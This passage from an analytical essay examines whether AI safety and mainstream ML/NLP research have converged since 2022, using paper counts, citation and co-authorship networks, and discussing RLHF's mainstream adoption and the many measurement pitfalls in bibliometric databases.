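| Growth, 2024–2025 | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |

Safety research, interpretability and RLHF all grew faster than AI research in general, which grew 3.6-fold between 2021 and 2025 in Maganur and Kejriwal's collection of AI preprints. RLHF grew by far the most over the whole period, but it started from only 25 papers. Its sharpest rise, more than sixfold, came in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. By 2025 it was growing at about the same rate as safety research as a whole, and interpretability was growing faster than either.

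The 2025 figures of 1,777 and 3,813 come from searches for different phrases, so a paper can appear in the first count without appearing in the second. The figures therefore don't mean that nearly half of safety papers are about RLHF.

According to the genealogy's author, these counts are only a rough guide to research activity, and the shape of each curve is more reliable than the exact numbers. A new term often becomes common years after the research begins. For example, the title and abstract of the 2017 paper contain none of the terms "RLHF", "reward model", "DPO" or "preference optimization", so a search for those exact phrases would miss it. The author also widened the searches several times and attributes much of the apparent growth to this. The final version applies the same search to every year, which should reduce the problem. But the name "DPO" dates only from 2023, so including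 it can raise only the later counts.

The search term "interpretability" alone matched papers from almost every part of machine learning. Replacing it with narrower terms such as "mechanistic interpretability", "sparse autoencoders" and "probing" cut the count severalfold. The resulting trend partly reflects how popular the mechanistic interpretability community's terms were, and NLP researchers had begun to use those terms for their own work.

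### Was RLHF "absorbed" into mainstream research?

The genealogy divides research directions into those that are rising, those that faded, and those that the mainstream absorbed, and it places RLHF in the last group. Its author says RLHF disappeared from discussions of safety because it had succeeded and become a standard way to train commercial language models, and that papers about it multiplied because everyone now needed it. The author presents such explanations as interpretations that others may dispute.

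There is good evidence that the method became standard. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as an established engineering technique. The November 2026 version lists "alignment", in quotation marks, as one of several early applications, along with summarizing text and answering questions from web pages. Lambert recalls that in early 2023 RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training, which is everything developers do to improve a language model after it has learned to predict text. RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Newer methods reward a model for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Researchers may therefore use fewer of the genealogy's search terms even if they continue to build on RLHF.

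The claim that RLHF left the safety field has less support. The last event in the genealogy's table for reward modelling, the part of RLHF that learns a reward from people's choices, is from 2017. But the table's author chose which events to record and warns against reading it as a measure of activity. Smart and colleagues still treated RLHF papers as the core of alignment research in August 2026.

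A method can spread without bringing communities together. An NLP group might use free DPO software to make a model write shorter summaries, and cite only the Stanford paper. Its work would match the genealogy's search even if the group had no contact with the safety community.

The 1,777 papers from 2025 could include many like this. They could also include papers by safety researchers, joint papers by the two communities, and papers by preference-based RL specialists who now use a more fashionable name for their subject. Each possibility fits a different account of the growth in safety research, and counting papers isn't enough to distinguish between them.

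Existing maps of the field can't distinguish between these possibilities either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* includes "human feedback" among its safety keywords, so it would usually count an RLHF paper by an RL professor and a safety researcher as collaboration within safety. The safe RL cluster in *AI Safety for Everyone* is based on which terms appear in the same title or abstract, so it doesn't show who wrote papers together.

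### How success can make citations disappear

A citation study of RLHF would also face the problem that people often stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes very familiar. Few physicists who mention general relativity cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation" in 1968 and considered it the highest form of recognition.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how often papers mention a discovery without citing the work that founded it. Using the full text of about a million arXiv papers, they trained a topic model, a program that finds groups of words and references that tend to occur together. The model identified phrases that almost always refer to one discovery and the founding papers usually cited for it. If a paper used such a phrase but cited none of the founding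 papers, they counted a hidden citation. They also asked specialists to name the founding papers for 20 topics, and the model had found about 90% of them.

They found 343 physics topics with hidden citations. On average, the founding papers had almost as many hidden citations as ordinary ones (0.98 to 1), although Meng and colleagues consider the figures for individual papers provisional. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many. They also calculated

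p(cite | mention) = papers that mention the discovery and cite a founding paper / all papers that mention it

This fell by about 20% in the 20 years after a discovery. It was also much lower for topics that researchers mentioned more often (a correlation of −0.61), but was almost unrelated to a topic's citation count.

The patterns in computer science were similar, with "deep RL" as one example. The arXiv texts end in January 2019, before RLHF became popular, so the study has no direct evidence about it. But RLHF fits the conditions well, since researchers mention it very often and its name is short and distinctive. In physics, the phrase that later came to stand for a founding paper was missing from that paper's title and abstract in 78.8% of cases, just as "RLHF" is missing from those of the 2017 paper.

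This could mislead an analyst. Suppose academics publish 1,000 papers each year, and the analyst counts how many cite the 2017 paper.

| Year | Papers that use RLHF | Of those, papers that cite the 2017 paper | Share of users who cite it | Share of all papers that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Second | 400 | 100 | 25% | 10% |
| Third | 500 | 60 | 12% | 6% |

In the second year, the share of all papers that cite the 2017 paper rises because many more people use the method. In the third year, that share falls, although use is still growing. An analyst who looked only at citations from academic papers to safety papers would conclude that the communities were drifting apart, even though academics were relying on the safety community's method more than ever.

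Researchers can also cite a later paper instead of the founding one. In physics, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another paper that cited the founding paper. Academics who use DPO could likewise cite the Stanford team's paper, which cites the 2017 paper. A standard citation network would record the citation of the Stanford paper as one academic citing another, and the safety community would appear to have had no influence. An analyst could also count two-step paths, but would need to compare the count with one for randomly chosen references to see how many to expect by chance.

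An author may leave out a source from ignorance, so obliteration shouldn't be the default explanation for a missing citation. Obliteration is more plausible if the author names the method and cites a later work on it. There is no clear sign yet that this has happened to RLHF. Even *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still cites the 2017 paper, and economists could read that survey without any interest in AI safety. But one survey can't show what most authors do, and measuring p(cite | mention) for RLHF would require the full text of papers from each year since 2017.

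### RLHF papers as the seeds of alignment research

Smart and colleagues wanted to know what alignment researchers mean by "human values". One co-author, Ahmed, had earlier studied the safety community's culture, and the others include researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and Trinity College Dublin. They started with four "seed" papers that they considered canonical: the 2017 paper, OpenAI's 2022 paper and the two from Anthropic. They then used Semantic Scholar to find 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited the seeds. Each seed has more than 1,000 citations, so their search criteria, which concerned "value alignment", presumably excluded most of the citing papers.

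Smart and colleagues sorted the papers by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two people read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. Of the 94 papers, 79% didn't define or describe values, 82% used people's preferences as a substitute, and 91% didn't specify which groups of people a system should follow. Smart and colleagues argue that the field has adopted a narrow economic view in which values are stable, measurable and belong to individuals.

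Some of these results follow from the choice of seed papers. RLHF is designed to learn from preferences, so papers that build on it usually treat preferences as the thing to learn. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this for one finding, that 87% of the papers use some form of utility maximization (choosing whatever scores highest on a single measure of value).

The readers also disagreed more often than the text suggests. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the rates in their table average about 70%. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.22. The result on preferences is somewhat more reliable, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47.

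In the 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, the largest cluster was theoretical work that appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum. Four years later, Smart and colleagues used four company papers on training AI systems as their seeds and presented them as the works that defined technical alignment. On this view, RLHF remained part of alignment research when it became popular, and the meaning of "alignment" expanded to include the ordinary training of language models. Many academics who do such training would then count as alignment researchers without having to join the older community.

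Six people chose the four seed papers, using their own judgement and looking for high citation counts. A search that starts from RLHF papers and follows citations forward will find a field centred on RLHF. Theoretical work that cites none of the four papers can't enter the sample.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, gives a different picture of the field because it used a different search. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for work on value alignment up to November 2023. They accepted only final publications in computer science, and added search terms on virtue ethics, the social contract and systems with several interacting agents when these topics proved relevant. The search initially returned 734 results, and they selected 172 papers, including 44 from other papers' reference lists. None of Smart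 and colleagues' four seeds is among the papers that contributed most to the review's six themes. Part of the difference must come from the dates, because most RLHF papers appeared after November 2023.

McKinlay and colleagues trace one common definition of value alignment to an influential 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works with a person while trying to infer what that person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote it with three of the Berkeley professors from the 2022 "agent alignment" cluster, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. If an analyst started from this paper instead of the four company papers, academic RL researchers would be among the founders of alignment research. Their citations to the 2017 paper would then count as links within the field, rather than as the evidence of a merger they would be if the analyst classed these researchers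 as outsiders.

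## What can these networks not detect?

The choice of starting papers can determine who counts as an alignment researcher, and studies of this question have several other sources of error. An error that stays the same every year distorts the measured level of contact between the communities but usually not the trend. Errors that changed after 2022 are more serious because they can create an apparent merger or hide a real one.

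### Work outside the databases

Much of the safety community's writing never becomes a paper. Besides the preprints and Alignment Forum posts that they compared in 2022, Kirchner and colleagues collected 3,217 other items, such as blog posts, reports, wiki entries and transcripts of talks. Preprints made up 12% of the total, or 50% counting those that their classifier added later. These shares give an idea of how much a study of preprints alone could leave out, but they don't measure research output, since many blog posts also appeared on the forum and a wiki entry takes far less work than a paper.

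Citation databases handle this material inconsistently. According to Strauss and colleagues, OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers but not papers that appear only on company websites. They write in a footnote that it has no papers from Anthropic, and in an appendix that its coverage of Anthropic and OpenAI can be sparse, so they collected both companies' papers from the web. In November 2025, Priem announced in *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* that the database had since added 190 million works. These came from institutional repositories and DataCite, a registry of research outputs, so papers on company websites may still be missing.

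Google Scholar is meant for sites that consist mainly of scholarly articles. Under its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, sites should label each article's title, author and date for the indexing software, and list references as formal citations under a heading. Forum posts often just link to their sources in the text, so the software has no reference list to read. Still, in the LessWrong discussion *what are the requirements for being citable*, a writer reports that Google Scholar had indexed at least one of their Alignment Forum posts, probably because of its formatting, but listed no citations to it. Eve (2014), in *Google Scholar will count a blog post as an article*, noticed that Google Scholar could also include a blog post because someone had cited it. If that still happens, posts that papers cite will be overrepresented among the forum posts in Google Scholar. Nobody seems to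 have published a count of the forum posts in Semantic Scholar.

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes much of its work as web pages on the Transformer Circuits Thread. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), one of the best known, has 25 authors, all at Anthropic. If a database omits it, a co-authorship network can lose up to 300 links, all within one company, and the safety community will seem more open to outsiders than it is.

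The effect on citations depends on their direction. In this invented example, safety papers make 40 references, academic papers make 100, and the database omits work that exists only on the web.

| References made by | To academic work | To safety papers in the database | To safety work only on the web | True cross-citation rate | Rate in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 12 | 8 | 20 | 30% | 60% |
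| Academic papers | 96 | 1 | 3 | 4% | 1% |

Safety researchers appear to cite academics twice as readily as they actually do, because most of their citations to each other are missing from the databases. Academics appear to ignore safety work almost completely. The error can also change over time. In 2022, some alignment researchers urged each other to put their best posts on arXiv. If many have done so, academic citations to safety work will have risen in the databases even if academics were already citing the same posts.

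A hand-compiled list of papers can show how much a database misses. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. If a database held 60 of them, its coverage of such papers would be about 75%, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. An analyst can also take references directly from web pages. For example, a page on the Transformer Circuits Thread has a machine-readable reference list that includes a 2019 study of attention in BERT by Christopher Manning and three colleagues. A database without the page would miss this citation from the safety community to academic NLP.

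### When the vocabulary changes but the people don't

Sorting authors by keyword can make two communities appear to merge when they haven't. Suppose that a group of NLP researchers write papers with each other at random and have no contact with the safety community. In 2021 none of them uses the word "safety". By 2024 a fifth of them describe the same research as safety work, so the analyst counts them as safety authors. Links between "safety" and "NLP" authors now make up 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the group's co-authorship links, exactly what random mixing predicts. The communities seem to have merged completely, although nobody has a new co-author. If everyone in the group later adopts the word, the share falls back to zero and the group looks like an insular safety community.

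Tests can overstate how reliable keywords are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* reports that its safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers tested. But Roytburg and Miller took those papers from the same surveys they had used to choose the keywords, so the papers probably matched the list better than safety papers in general would.

Labels based on what people published before 2022 avoid much of this problem, because later changes in wording can't affect them. The table takes 1,000 hypothetical researchers who published safety papers in 2025 and groups them by their earlier work.

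| Publications before 2022 | Authors | What they probably did |
|---|---|---|
| With safety organisations or on the Alignment Forum | 150 | Stayed in the safety community |
| Academic papers on the same problems | 350 | Continued their work, perhaps under a new name |
| Academic papers on other problems | 200 | Moved into safety research |
| None | 300 | Entered research after 2021 |

A keyword count would show only that there are 1,000 safety authors. The table shows that 200 established academics changed subject and that a larger number may have changed only their vocabulary. To decide whether someone still works on the same problems, an analyst should compare the reference lists of their old and new papers, since the titles may use different words for the same thing. The analyst can then count how often the 150 safety researchers wrote with the 550 academics each year.

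The main weakness of this method is that it leaves out the 300 newcomers. Suppose they hold 30% of the link-ends and people choose co-authors at random. In a network of 1,000 links, only 490 would join two people whose backgrounds are known. If 49 of these cross between the communities, the cross-community share is 10% of the links that can be classified. In the whole network, the share could range from 4.9%, if none of the other 510 links cross, to 55.9%, if they all do. This range widens each year as more newcomers arrive.

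Excluding newcomers is a poor solution, because doctoral students who meet both communities early may be the most likely to connect them. Roytburg and Miller concede that their network, which leaves out anyone with only one paper, may represent newcomers less well. Analysts could instead ask a random sample of newcomers which community they identify with.

Past publications also provide little information about people who did unpublished work at companies. People who already belonged to both communities, possibly including some of the Berkeley RL professors, don't fit a single label. It would be best to give them their own category and report the results with and without them.

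### Mistaken identities

Databases sometimes treat several people as one. Li and colleagues found that OpenAlex credits an author called Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications under various names and affiliations. Such errors are especially common with Chinese names, although Li and colleagues think the errors had little effect on their results. OpenAlex can also treat one person as several. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found that OpenAlex had split Lijun Sun into five identities.

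Errors in identifying authors can make the two fields look more or less connected than they are. Suppose a J. Wang in safety research has ten co-authors and a different J. Wang in NLP has 30. If the database combines them, it falsely links 300 pairs of researchers through a shared co-author and makes J. Wang look like an important bridge between the fields. If the database instead splits a real bridge author into two people, the network loses a real connection.

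It is hard to say how common the problem is. *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (2024) looked for people who seem to have begun their careers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. The anomaly rate was over 80% for authors without affiliation data and about 60% for authors with it. Some of these cases could be genuine, and the rates don't measure the share of false links, but they are high enough to make it risky to rely on unchecked author records.

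ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves, helps to tell people apart, but in the transportation study it covered only about 56% of author–paper pairs, and OpenAlex sometimes attached an ORCID to the wrong person. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) describes a method that institutions can use to test a database's author records themselves. For a study of convergence, the most useful check is to look up the leading bridge authors by hand, because there are few of them and a mistake about one can affect thousands of paths.

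Databases also make errors about where authors work. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, reports that author profiles often list dozens of institutions, many of which the person never belonged to. *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026) found that Scopus had placed some Ukrainian scholars in Mozambique and Vietnam, and had sometimes given every author of a paper all of the paper's affiliations. If that second error occurred on a paper by a university and a company, every author would appear to work in both sectors.

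Rules that assign each author one employer can hide connections between institutions. When an author listed several institutions, Strauss and colleagues chose one of the 11 they were studying if they could. A professor in Edinburgh with a part-time job at Google would therefore count only as a Google author, and a paper by that professor and Google staff would look like company research. Analysts can avoid this by keeping every printed affiliation and reporting how much the result changes under different rules. Printed affiliations can still miss a connection, such as when a student on a fellowship lists only their university.

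### What does a citation mean?

Most citations don't express agreement or disagreement. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the citations in 1,746 papers from three NLP conferences in 2025. Of these citations, 21% were supporting, 19% were contrasting, and 60% only mentioned the work. The model's labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers (a kappa of 0.60). Contrasting citations include those of rival methods that a paper tries to improve on, so they can reflect closer engagement than a neutral mention.

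If citations between the communities followed the same pattern, more than half of any rise in cross-citation could be background references. A safety researcher may also cite an NLP paper to please a likely reviewer, and that motive would be hard to detect from the text. No study seems to have classified the citations between these two communities, so the proportions could be quite different.

Methods exist for classifying citations by their purpose. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) labelled 134,127 citations in over 20,000 NLP papers, distinguishing works essential to a paper's contribution from those that only show where it fits in the literature. But classifiers make enough mistakes to obscure a trend. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020), an overview of such research, lists reported accuracies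 including 70.5%, 77% and 92.2%.

Suppose 10% of cross-citations are essential and a classifier is right 77% of the time for essential and non-essential citations alike. It will label 0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.23 = 28% of them essential. If the true share doubles to 20%, it will label 34% essential, so a doubling looks like a small increase. The analyst can correct for this by labelling a sample by hand for each year and estimating the error rates. A simpler method is to count how often a paper mentions each reference, since repeated mentions are a rough sign that a work mattered. In one study from the overview, which covered 350 papers, only a quarter of references appeared more than once in the text.

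A newer problem is that language models now help write papers. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from the 2025 papers and asked six models to write replacements with references. The human authors had cited themselves or a direct co-author in 7–10% of cases, compared with 0.5–1.6% for the models. The other papers the models cited were also farther away in the co-authorship network, and for supporting and neutral citations, the models tended to choose more famous papers than people did.

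An academic who lets a model suggest references might therefore cite a well-known safety paper without having read it or heard of its authors. If many academics do this, citations between the two fields will have risen in the latest years without any more contact between their researchers. The size of this effect is unknown because the experiment doesn't show how many suggested references authors accept. It also measured distances for only 26.5% of the human citations, and that subset underrepresents people with few publications, including many in industry.

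### What does a joint paper mean?

Shared authorship is stronger evidence of contact than a citation, but some authors contribute little. Honorary authorship means listing someone, often a senior researcher, who did too little work to qualify as an author. Kirchner and colleagues mention it as one possible reason some alignment preprints have more than 60 authors while forum posts usually have fewer than five. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is in AI safety.

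One honorary author can noticeably affect a small network. If ten safety researchers add a machine learning professor's name to their paper out of courtesy, ten of the paper's 55 co-author links (18%) cross between the communities, and none reflects real collaboration. A constant rate of honorary authorship would inflate the number of cross-community links every year without creating a trend. If author lists grow longer or famous names become more valuable, the inflation will grow too.

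Contribution statements give some evidence of who did what. Elhage and colleagues, for example, mark their core research and core infrastructure contributors and describe each author's work. An analyst could count only links between core contributors, but authors write these statements themselves and may overstate one another's contributions.

Co-author records on early forum posts understate collaboration. The Alignment Forum did not let all users add co-authors until 2019, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that many still didn't know about the feature in 2022, so some joint work appears under one name. A network that includes the forum could show collaboration rising after 2019 partly because people had learned to record it. Searching the text of older posts for phrases such as "joint work with" would recover some of the missing links.

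### Slow citations and changing databases

Citation networks are slow to show change because papers cite older work. Liu and colleagues found that the works cited in the 2025 NLP papers were on average 2.3 years old for contrasting citations, 2.9 for supporting ones and 3.1 for neutral ones. If the lag was similar in earlier years, a typical reference in a 2023 paper is to work from about 2020. Studies that end in 2023, like the largest citation study of interpretability, would therefore show little of a merger that began with ChatGPT, even if it was well under way. An analyst can detect change sooner by counting only references to works from the previous two years, and comparing how often academics cite recent safety papers with how often they cite academic papers of the same age.

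The newest papers are also the most likely to be missing. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of generative AI papers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft fell noticeably between 2020 and 2024. Their data show similar declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, even though AI preprints in general more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. They suggest that companies were keeping more research to themselves, but that can't easily explain the declines at universities, so some of the drop is probably due to missing data. Missing data would lower the count of joint papers, but it would change their share only if they were more likely to be missing than other papers.

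A database update can also look like a trend. The November 2025 rewrite of OpenAlex improved its coverage of references, according to *Walden*, a comparison of the versions from September 2025 and February 2026. An analyst who collected older papers before the rewrite and newer ones afterwards could mistake the improved coverage for an increase in citations between the communities.

Affiliation data got worse at about the same time. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, analysed over 13 million articles from large commercial publishers and concluded that the decline probably happened because the publishers supplied too little information, though the rewrite seems to have caused technical problems too. With fewer employers recorded, a program can recognise fewer papers as joint work by a university and a company. Many machine learning conferences don't use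 these publishers, so the effect on safety research may be small.

An analyst should take the data for all years from the same version of a database, then repeat the count a year or two later. If the figures for 2024 change substantially, the first count for that year was premature.

### Common causes

A real rise in links between the two communities may have nothing to do with efforts to bring them together. After 2022, researchers in almost every part of AI turned to language models and began to cite the same works. Companies also hired people from many fields, some of whom then wrote papers together because they had the same employer.

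A comparison with other fields would help separate these explanations. Suppose citations between safety and NLP rise from 30% to 50% of the level expected by chance, while citations between computer vision and NLP rise from 30% to 48% in the same years. Most of the increase between safety and NLP would then probably come from the general move to language models. If citations between computer vision and NLP had stayed at 30%, there would be a stronger case that something specific had happened between safety and NLP.

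Deliberate attempts to connect the two communities are easier to test because they have dates. An analyst could compare authors whose papers were barely accepted to the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop with those whose papers were narrowly rejected, since the two sets of authors should be similar in other respects. If the accepted authors had more co-authors from the other community two years later, the workshop probably helped. With only a few hundred submissions, the test could miss a modest effect, and rejected authors might have attended anyway.

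### Contact without a publication

Some of the most important exchanges appear in neither network. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also communicate through talks, instant messages, and semi-publicly shared manuscripts and notes. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability team describes some findings that it will probably never turn into papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. An academic who reads about a failed experiment there and drops a similar project has learned from the safety community but has no paper in which to cite the update.

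Networks therefore understate contact, perhaps by more since OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish.

Other records could fill part of the gap. Website logs and surveys can show who reads what, and the 2016 study of NLP citations also examined which references online readers follow. Acknowledgements name people who commented on a draft. Workshop programmes list speakers but not the audience. Peer review is harder to study because reviewers are usually anonymous, but some conferences publish the reviews, as NeurIPS did for the 2017 paper on human preferences.

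Hiring may be the best place to start, because CVs and personal websites are public and give dates. An analyst could follow everyone who completed a doctorate in a set of NLP groups between 2018 and 2025 and count how many went to safety organisations. The analyst would also need to count moves in the other direction, because graduates could leave for safety organisations without changing the academic groups.
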